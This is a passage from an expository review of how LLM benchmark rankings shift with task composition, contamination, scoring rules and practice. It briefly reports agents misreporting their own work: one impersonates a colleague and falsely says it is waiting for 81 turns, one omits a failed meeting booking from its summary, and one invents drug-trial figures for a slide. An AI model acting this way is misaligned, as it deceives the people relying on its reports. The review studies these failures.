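If A and B both fix 60% of their mistakes, A leads again, finishing 78% of valuations to B's 77%. Fixing mistakes helps most on the steps that have the most of them, and A's growth-rate step improves from 0.50 to 0.80. If B fixes 90% and A still fixes 60%, B leads by 94% to 78%. Fixing mistakes can therefore create or remove a reversal, depending on which model is better at it.

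Constant repair also makes very long jobs possible. A model that makes one error per thousand steps would have practically no chance of getting through a million steps unaided. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that did so by taking votes on each move in a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Its error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But unlike a growth rate, every move in this puzzle has a known correct answer.

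On less tidy work, agents often miss chances to correct an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the error to its origin in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

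In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents fix their mistakes. It does suggest that failed runs often contained the information needed for a repair. Going back to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

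### Tools that pass alone

*MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 small automation projects. Each project links about nine tools, which are short programs that do one job each, through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. The models first had to put a shuffled workflow back in order. They then wrote missing tools, which the study tested one at a time and all together. Finally, they had to complete a half-built workflow and write the program that runs it from start to finish.

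| Model | Reordering | Single tools | All tools together | Whole workflow runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 63.8% | 41% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.0% | 62.3% | 45% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.7% | 53.5% | 34% | 57% |
| o3 | 83.7% | 56.7% | 39% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 75.7% | 40.1% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.7% | 53.1% | 33% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet scores 1.5 points higher than Haiku on single tools, 4 points lower when the tools have to work together, and 5 points higher on whole workflows. Chance could account for all three gaps, so they are weak evidence that the ranking reverses.

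The comparison with Qwen3-Next is much stronger evidence. Of the 11 models, Claude Sonnet has the highest average score across reordering and single tools (74.9%) and Qwen3-Next the lowest (57.9%). But Qwen3-Next gets 44 of the 100 workflows to run and Claude Sonnet 15, a gap of more than four standard errors. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between this average and the share of working workflows is about −0.05. For single-tool scores alone, it is about −0.3. With 11 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

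Independent errors can't explain the results for tools. If nine tools each worked 63.8% of the time independently, all nine would work in under 2% of projects, far below Claude Sonnet's 41%. Either the working tools are concentrated in certain projects or the joint tests are more lenient. Among failures in running workflows that left a usable error record, the largest group (32%) came from steps that passed a tool data in a form it doesn't accept. The tool that produced the data and the tool that received it can both work correctly, so testing either one alone would not reveal the fault.

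The reversal between Claude Sonnet and Qwen3-Next may depend on the test allowing each model only one attempt, without running its code. About 40% of Claude Sonnet's failures were syntax or import errors. These produce an error message as soon as the program runs, so an agent that could read the message would probably fix many of them. The ranking by whole workflows is the relevant one for buyers who want working code in a single reply, but it might be as misleading as the subtask average for buyers who will use the models as agents.

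### Handing work to a colleague

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in different jobs. Each agent has its own tools and memory, and has to ask another agent for anything outside its role. Forty of the tasks are workflows with three subtasks in sequence, which might be recording a problem, fixing it and telling everyone concerned.

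On these workflows, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completes 78.33% of the subtasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes 69.17%, but both finish 50% of the tasks. Each model finished 20 tasks, which account for 60 of its completed subtasks. On the 20 tasks it failed, DeepSeek completed 34 subtasks before going wrong, and Claude completed 23. DeepSeek's nine-point lead therefore comes entirely from tasks it did not finish. That extra progress has some value if an employee can take over where the model stopped, but very little if the employee has to start again.

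Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between subtask and task scores is about 0.95, so the two scores rank the models similarly and differ mostly in level. Part of this agreement comes from the scoring method. A model that fails one subtask automatically fails the later ones, so its subtask score already contains much of its task score.

The benchmark's 160 shorter workflow tasks make a fairer comparison, because they are separate items:

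| Model | Shorter workflow tasks | Three-part tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.6% | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4 scores almost the same as Claude on the shorter tasks but finishes only a tenth as many of the longer ones. It beats Qwen3.5-35B by 15 points on the shorter tasks but trails it by 17.5 points on the longer ones. Both gaps with Qwen3.5-35B are more than two standard errors, though this pair of models, like the first, is among the most striking of many.

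GPT-5.4 fails mostly at the end, when an agent has to send emails, book meetings and post messages. In one task, the first two subtasks were correct and the email was sent. The agent then tried to book a meeting in a calendar called "alice@techcorp.com", but the system's name for it was "alice-primary". The system returned an error saying that no such calendar existed. The agent continued with the remaining steps and left the meeting out of its final summary. With GPT-5.4, the agent that handles these communications passed in only 10 of 31 cases. Clearer instructions about calendar names might prevent a good part of these failures, so the problem may be a poor match between one model and one set of tools more than a lack of ability at office work.

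The last subtask was hard for nearly every model. On average, 77.3% of runs got the first subtask right, 61.4% the first two and 24.5% all three, so only 40% of the runs that got the first two right also completed the third. An agent's success also depended on its position in the chain. The agent that maintains the company's help articles passed 64.4% of the time when the task began with it, but 34.4% when the task began with the human resources agent, often because the instructions it received were missing or incomplete.

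Yu and colleagues highlight another reversal, between the two Qwen models. The larger one completes more subtasks (56.7% against 52.5%) but fewer tasks (six against nine). Chance could easily produce that difference in tasks, but their explanation is plausible. They suggest that in the last subtask, the larger model tends to attempt a colleague's share of the work itself, without the tools to do it.

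### Correct inputs to the last stage

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents analyze videos of fruit flies. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking each fly to testing whether switching on certain neurons changes how the flies walk. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical stage when given it as a separate task, but when an agent had to build the whole pipeline, that stage failed in every trial.

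One likely cause was the tracking of the flies' bodies, which no agent managed even as a separate task. Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' tracking with correct data, but the final stage still failed every time. When they supplied correct results from *all* the earlier stages, the final stage passed in two of three trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and one of three for GPT-5.4. Bad inputs were therefore a large part of the problem, and they came from more than one stage.

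The agents also did worse at individual stages inside the pipeline than when they worked on one stage at a time, including stages whose tests didn't depend on earlier results. Inside the pipeline, they trained simpler models, and nearly half of the model files they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format, although the instructions were the same. Multiplying the separate scores therefore overestimates performance on the whole pipeline, whereas in APIFlow-Bench doing so underestimated it. Two agents with three trials each are too few to show whether the loss would change a ranking.

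It does offer some evidence on how well agents judge their own work. For the stage that locates the flies' body parts, agents had a numerical error to minimize, and in 9 of the 11 trials where they produced several versions, they submitted the best one. For tracking, they had to judge the quality themselves. In 6 of 8 such trials they submitted something worse than an earlier version, and in 4 it was worse than their first attempt. Performance on a subtask with a ready-made measure of success may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will do when it has to decide for itself whether the work is good enough.

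### Work a banker could send

BankerToolBench is the closest test of the valuation itself. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) developed its 100 tasks with investment bankers, based on requests that junior bankers receive. A person needs five hours on average to complete one. The model gets company filings, market data and office software, and has to produce the spreadsheets, slides and reports. An automated grader checks these against a rubric with about 150 requirements per task.

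GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models but failed nearly half of the requirements by weight. Bankers who rated a sample of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 considered none of it ready to send as it was. GPT-5.4 met every critical requirement on 2% of tasks, seven other models did so on 1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on none. By that standard, GPT-5.4 is one task ahead of Grok 4, although their average rubric scores are 58 and 31. As with Epoch AI's tasks, the standard is too strict to rank the models.

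Some requirements apply only to the work as a whole. In one set of slides, a company's revenue for the past year appeared as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. A question about either slide could have a good answer, but the client would still notice that the two figures disagree.

Spreadsheets had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 produced files that looked promising but typed in most of the key values as fixed numbers instead of formulas. GPT-5.4 did the same in a model of a merger between Datadog and PagerDuty. It calculated everything in a separate program and pasted in the results, so a banker who changed the purchase price would see nothing else change. That file scored 22 out of 100. On a test like FinQA, a correct figure would get full marks with or without a formula behind it.

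In the bankers' tasks, agents also fixed most of the failed commands and data requests within the same run, but they missed other mistakes. Failed commands and requests usually return an error message, while a made-up figure in a table does not. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted that it needed a better source for a drug's trial results, found no filings, and then put specific invented results on the slide.

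The models' ranking depends on the kind of work. On BankerToolBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on client and marketing materials (60.3 against 58.8) and much lower on financial modeling (49.0 against 57.5). But the benchmark doesn't test the component skills separately, so it can't show whether a subtask average would have misranked these models or how much of the failure comes from putting the parts together. Scores rose when the bankers added background knowledge and formatting advice to the requests, which suggests that some of the parts were themselves weak.

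### When the order survives

Requiring every part to be right doesn't always change the ranking. SciCode is a set of research programming problems, each divided into several subtasks, and a model solves a problem only if it solves all of them. In *Priming* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues report both scores for seven models:

| Model | Subtasks solved | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|
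| Qwen3-32B | 38.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, further trained | 37.1% | 13.1% |
| GKA hybrid, 32B | 30.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| GKA hybrid, 8B | 27.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, further trained | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| GDN hybrid, 8B | 11.0% | 2.5% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, although the scores fall by more than half. Errors must also cluster here, because even with only three subtasks per problem, Qwen3-32B would solve about 6% of problems if its errors were independent, and it solves 15.9%.

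The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both columns come from the same problems and all seven models descend from the Qwen3 family. Related models are likely to do worse on the same subtasks, and if the stronger ones are ahead on nearly every subtask, an all-or-nothing rule lowers every model's score without changing the order. The order changes only if the models differ in something the average doesn't show. A might be much worse than B at one required step, as with the growth rate, or the two might differ in an untested skill, in how much their errors overlap, or in how well they correct those errors.

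Task scores can be much lower than subtask scores even when both rank systems in the same order. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests administrative work in healthcare, Claude Opus 4.6 completes 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of tasks when it gets guidance and a text description of each web page. When it works from screenshots as a computer-use agent, it completes 78.4% of subtasks and 36.3% of tasks. The first setup is ahead on both measures.

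Rankings are less stable when many failures are close misses. *FACET* (2026) found that only 20.94% of completed runs on its command-line tasks met every condition, and that many failures were close to success. If a model keeps missing the same single condition, one added instruction could turn many of its failures into passes and move it up the ranking, while its average over the separate conditions would barely change.

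## Test preparation and scoring rules that change the order

Training a model on tasks like those in a test can raise its score, and developers do very different amounts of this training. One model can therefore outrank another because it was trained more on such tasks, without being better at the skill being tested.

### Practice on the same kind of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using the benchmark's own questions. They don't consider this cheating. A developer might, for example, mix question-and-answer pairs into the pre-training text or choose the mixture of text that leads to the best benchmark scores.

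"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. With equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The study then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

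To check that practice could produce such a lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of some older models and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. After both groups received the same further training, the leads fell to 0.6 points.

The format of the question mattered too. In the usual version of two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorised answers probably don't explain the lead.

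### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method. They used 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, and 61 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples, going through them five times at each of three learning rates. They kept the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions and scored it on the benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

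They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, tau averaged 0.52 across the 276 benchmark pairs, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With it, tau averaged 0.76, or about 88% agreement, and rose for all but two benchmark pairs.

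Natural Questions Open and ARC-Challenge both test question answering, but the tau between their model rankings was only 0.43 before fine-tuning, rising to 0.79 afterwards. On Natural Questions Open, fine-tuning moved Qwen1.5-14B from about 50th of 61, next to a 335-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to about 14th. (These ranks are approximate because the published chart shifts models within their margins of error to make the two lists agree as far as possible.) One likely reason for these changes is that Natural Questions Open requires a written answer instead of a choice among options, so a correct answer can lose the point if it is phrased in the wrong way.

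The study has some evidence that the agreement doesn't arise simply because fine-tuning makes models more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on documents written in 2025, after all the models had come out. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it, compared with only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions.

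Much of the agreement comes from differences in size, however:

| Models compared | Average tau, tested as they are | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gemma family | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Llama family | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

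Giving models equal practice before a test helps least when the models are similar in strength, and buyers usually choose among such models. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, so there is a clear order to recover. The Yi models were trained with similar amounts of computing, and equal practice barely helps to rank them.

### Buying a model as sold

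Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking after fine-tuning as a ranking of potential, which suits a firm that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. A bank that will use a model as sold needs to know how well it works now, and Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary testing remains useful for that. If the developer has trained the model heavily on financial tables, the bank benefits from that training.

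But the bank benefits only if the practice carries over to its own work. Suppose Model A scores 85 on a table test and Model B 78, and that after the same fine-tuning they score 86 and 88. Much of A's original lead then came from familiarity with the test. That familiarity would help a bank that asks questions in the same form, but the lead might disappear at a bank that writes its own instructions and includes a few worked examples. Neither bank would know which model writes the better valuation, because the study compared its 24 narrow subtasks only with each other and with perplexity, which doesn't establish criterion validity.

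The method is also hard to apply to closed models because it requires changing a model's parameters, which some commercial providers don't easily allow. A weaker substitute, which also works with closed models, is to put worked examples in the prompt. Five examples per test raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the gain from fine-tuning.

The choice of practice material can also affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They tested only one model this way, so the result doesn't show a change in order, but the choice of examples could favour one model over another.

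Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no training set. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model beat the original by 27 points on average. Afterwards the gap almost vanished, although a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. Models did nearly as well on a half of the questions that was held out of the training, which suggests that the gains don't depend much on practising on the test's own questions. This method also changes the model's parameters, so it doesn't solve the problem of closed models.

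### When the test itself leaks

Contamination means the test items were in the training data. It raises scores but changes the models' order only if some gain more than others. Two studies from late 2026 report very different results on how often that happens.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models by their recorded answers to 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, once with the original wording and once with paraphrases. A model that memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A ranking based on entirely new questions of the same type still had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking.

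The method can detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also scored models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when they used the paraphrases. In their simulation, contamination had to give half of the models an advantage of about 16 points before the order changed noticeably. Among the public models, 95% of the estimated advantages were 3.5 points or less.

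The 47 models come from generations such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and newer ones may be worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on four recent base models and 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test, word for word and with the right answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The researchers then recalculated each average with zero credit for every item the model had recited:

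| Base model | Average score | With no credit for recited items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last. That is good reason to distrust its first place, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the correction also removes points for questions it could have answered without having seen them. In the published figures, ERNIE recited 80% of GSM8K and got about 92% of those questions right, but it still got about 87% of the rest right. It may be good at such problems, or it may have memorised more of them than it recited, and only a test on new questions could show where it ranks.

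Tests of longer work can leak too. Terminal-Bench 4.0, part of the Artificial Analysis index, grades agents with hidden checks. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden check uses. An automated judge found signs of such knowledge in 9 of 63 tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

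Altered tasks don't necessarily change the order, though. On 89 coding tasks, changes to the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, and both scores may have dropped partly because the altered tasks were harder.

Buyers can rarely correct for any of this themselves. According to *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and outsiders can't measure the overlap directly without access to that data.

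### The same answers under two scoring rules

Even with equal preparation and no leaks, the models' ranking can depend on how the tester marks the answers. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave 12 models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, covering the meaning of rules, arithmetic, the order of events, and whether two passages contradict each other. Pall marked the same answers in two ways.

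Strict matching accepts an answer that is identical to the reference, has sufficiently similar wording, or contains exactly the same set of numbers. For questions about contradictions, it checks for a yes or no. The alternative was a small language model, phi4-mini, which judged whether each answer was right. (The yes-or-no questions kept their strict marks.) These are six of the 12 models:

| Model | Strict matching | Strict rank | Model judge |
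|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5% | 2 | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 3 | 88.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% | 6 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks tenth under strict matching and first under the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets the same score under both, but most other models overtake it under the judge. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.27. With 12 models, that is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.4, so the rankings may be unrelated or weakly related, but strong agreement is unlikely.

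Many of the smaller moves could be luck, since the judge's scores span less than 8 points. The reversal between the two Gemini models is more solid. Flash leads by 13.5 points under strict matching and Pro leads by 5.1 under the judge, or about 5 and 2.7 standard errors if the questions are independent. (They come from only 34 documents, so the true margins are somewhat less impressive.)

Answer format is the most obvious possible explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict scores of 90% on the meaning of rules but only 49% on arithmetic. The arithmetic prompt required models to show their steps, while the general instructions required answers without preamble. An answer that shows its steps contains numbers the reference lacks, so it fails the number comparison and can pass only on wording. But when Pall tested whether answer length explained which rejected answers the judge accepted, the link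 disappeared after adjusting for task and model. The way models present their answers probably matters, but the study doesn't establish what about it matters.

Strict matching can also be too generous. Under the formula for similar wording, "not later than sixty days" would score about 0.9 against a reference of "not later than thirty days". That is above the pass mark of 0.72, though a compliance officer would give no credit for the wrong deadline.

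The choice of judge also matters. Pall compared phi4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of 874 answers, and they agreed on 80%. On 174 disagreements, human checking supported Gemini 57% of the time and phi4-mini 43%. Phi4-mini's judgements of DeepSeek-R1-Distill were particularly doubtful, as the human check rejected seven of the ten disputed answers from that model that phi4-mini had accepted. Pall chose phi4-mini because it is unrelated to any of the 12 models tested, so favouritism towards its own family can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place, although ordinary judging mistakes might contribute.

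How a tester combines two scoring rules can matter as much as the rules themselves. If an answer counts as correct when either strict matching or the judge accepts it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill moves from last place to a tie for first, because this combined rule can only add points.

The right scoring rule depends on how the answers will be used. If software reads a number straight from the model's reply, an answer in the wrong form is a failure, so a strict rule that mimics that software gives the relevant ranking. If an analyst reads the reply, the judge's ranking is more relevant, as long as the judge is accurate.

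Different formats also affect models unequally. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compared versions of OLMo 7B saved at different points in training. The model showed that it could solve analogy problems earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to write one. A demanding format may therefore widen the gap between weak and strong models, or rank a model below another that knows no more but has had more practice.

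Faults in the test can also change scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks flagged as faulty from five agent benchmarks raised the average score on all five. Even removing only the tasks with major faults shifted models' scores enough to matter for ranking.

### Room to think and the surrounding software

Many models reason in writing before they answer, and testers limit how much text a model can produce. Suppose one model gets 90% of questions right when it can finish, but reaches the limit before answering a fifth of them. It scores 72% and ranks below a more concise model that scores 80%. If the limit were high enough for the first model to finish every question, it would score about 90% and rank above the second.

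Pall originally limited models to between 200 and 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no set limit. In a second run that limited every model to 512 tokens, the scores of ten of the 11 models tested changed by at most 4.2 points under strict matching. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 10.6 points, enough to move it from last to second if the other scores had stayed the same. A higher limit can't explain this gain, because the model's limit fell from 2,048 tokens to 512. The second run also used a different provider for some models and recorded the answers differently, and Pall could not isolate the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available, so nobody could check whether the study's largest change in rank would remain under equal limits.

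The reasoning setting can matter even more than the limit. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index varies by 14 points depending on that setting. A firm that plans to pay only for low effort should compare models at low effort. It should also match the rest of the harness to the one it plans to use, since GPT-5 gained a lot from a template for its trading programs.

### Could this explain GPT-5.4's exam score?

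In FINESSE-Bench, GPT-5.4 ranked far lower on the exam-like questions than on the public ones, and trailed its predecessor GPT-5.2 by 14 points on the basic analyst questions. If the two models are equally good at these basic questions, something in the test must have made GPT-5.4 lose credit for about one in six of those it would otherwise have got right.

Strict matching can't be the cause, because GPT-5.2 judges the answers. Any bias towards its own company's models would more likely help GPT-5.4 than hurt it. A general problem with GPT-5.4's answer format should also have lowered its score on the public questions, but it scored only about one point below GPT-5.2 there. A problem limited to multiple-choice answers remains possible.

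A low reasoning setting fits the pattern better. It would lower scores only slightly on questions that need one division and more on questions that need several steps, and GPT-5.4's deficit grows from one point on the public group to almost five on the trading group. The 14-point deficit on *introductory* questions is harder to explain this way, and it is larger than any change in Pall's second run.

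GPT-5.4 may instead be weak at textbook finance questions. In the separate study by Islam and colleagues, it did no better than the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini on multiple-choice questions about personal finance. That makes a fault peculiar to FINESSE-Bench less likely, although both studies could have run GPT-5.4 with too little reasoning. Whatever the explanation, its rank on exam-like questions would have been a poor guide for a bank, because it did best of nine models on the bankers' tasks in BankerToolBench.

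The evidence therefore suggests that the scoring rule is not the cause, while the reasoning setting remains a plausible but unproven one. Running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on the same questions at several matched reasoning settings would test this. Counting blank or unfinished replies, and checking the chosen letters with a simple program, would show whether GPT-5.4 lost points because of the harness or the judge.

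## When an average does predict practical ability

Many of the faults described so far are specific to one test. A model's training may have included questions about tables, or it may lose points because of one test's answer format. If such faults differ from test to test, an average over many tests should dilute them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that although single benchmarks may be flawed, enough separate measurements of an ability should still give a good estimate of it. This is the strongest argument for ranking models by an average, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

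### One ability behind many scores

Psychologists express the idea as a common factor model. In its simplest form, each score has three parts:

score of model i on test j = λ_j g_i + s_ij + e_ij

Here g_i is the model's general ability, and λ_j is the test's loading, meaning how strongly its scores depend on that ability. The specific part, s_ij, covers whatever else makes the model good or bad at this test, such as practice with tables. The error, e_ij, is luck that would change if someone repeated the test with new questions.

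Suppose the scores on each test and the abilities all have a standard deviation of 1 across models, and every loading is 0.8. Ability then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in each test's scores, and the other two parts account for the remaining 36%. Any two tests correlate at 0.64 if their specific parts are unrelated.

Averaging k such tests leaves the ability part unchanged, because every test contains it. The variance of the rest shrinks to 0.36/k, because specific strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. The average therefore correlates with ability at

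λ / √(λ² + (1 − λ²)/k)

which is 0.80 for one test and 0.98 for twelve.

Practical work also has a loading and a specific part. If success at valuing companies has a loading of 0.8, as the tests do, one test correlates with it at 0.64 and the average of twelve tests at 0.78. Adding more tests could raise the correlation to at most 0.80, because averaging over tests doesn't remove the specific part of the job.

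The calculation fails if the specific parts are related. FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA all require skill with tables, so averaging the three keeps most of that skill's effect on the scores. Averaging can also cancel something the buyer needs. If one test shares half of its remaining variance with the valuation job, perhaps because both require a choice of growth rate, that test alone correlates with the job at 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, which would make it a slightly better guide than the average of twelve tests without this link.

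### How much one number captures

Researchers can check how well a single number summarises a table of scores by finding the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence tests. The share is higher for language models. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in a larger collection, although up to three components in that collection exceeded what random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) fitted a single common factor to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark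 had a loading above 0.76, so the 0.8 in the example is realistic.

The first component's share of the variance rises further when every model gets the same fine-tuning before each test. In Zhang and colleagues' table of 61 models and 24 benchmarks, it rose from 70% without this fine-tuning to 86% with it. For the Qwen models alone it reached 93%, which they describe as essentially rank one. In a table of exactly rank one, each score's difference from its test's average is one number for the model multiplied by one number for the test. If all the test numbers were positive, every test would put the models in the same order, and a buyer would need only one test to rank them.

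Some of the apparent variety in models' strengths may therefore come from uneven practice. But the 26 Qwen models range from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, and almost any set of tests would separate the smallest from the largest. The first component also rises with pre-training compute, so part of what looks like a single ability may just be scale.

### Ability, size and release date

Kearns examined the role of model size using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance. A curve based on parameter count alone explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor.

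Kearns then subtracted the score expected for a model of that size from each subtask score. The average correlation between subtasks fell to 0.48, so models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many subtasks together. Under the simple factor model, a correlation of 0.48 implies loadings of about 0.69, and an average of 19 such size-adjusted scores would correlate at 0.97 with the shared factor. That factor could be ability, but practice with multiple-choice questions would have the same effect, because all 19 subtasks use that format. Many models on the leaderboard are also closely related. An earlier study of the leaderboard kept only 591 of 3,862 models after removing redundant ones.

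Kearns interprets the dominant factor as a stand-in for size and proposes a "structured capabilities" model in which size affects several abilities. In this model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The thesis also reports a version that leaves out size but uses the same S-shaped relation between ability and score, and its three largest factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up because the shape of the relation changed, not because size was included.

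A prediction test in the thesis is more useful to a buyer. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used those estimates and the lowest 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the structured model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Both predicted much better than parameter count, so scores on other subtasks contain useful information that parameter count doesn't.

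Whether the common factor should be called "ability" is a question of construct validity. The answer matters less for criterion validity, because if larger models are better at both the tests and the valuations, an average will correctly rank a 70-billion-parameter model above a one-billion-parameter model.

For leading commercial models, whose sizes are mostly secret, release date plays a similar role. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard and found that release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. An average measures that progress well, but knowing that newer models are better doesn't help a buyer choose between two released in the same month.

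### Predicting scores on professional tasks

Zhu also provides some of the best evidence that an average can predict performance on tasks closer to paid work. Four of the 12 benchmarks contain such tasks: GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of tool-using agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. For each of these four, Zhu used the average of the other 11 benchmarks to predict the scores of models held out of the calculation. The sample was 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

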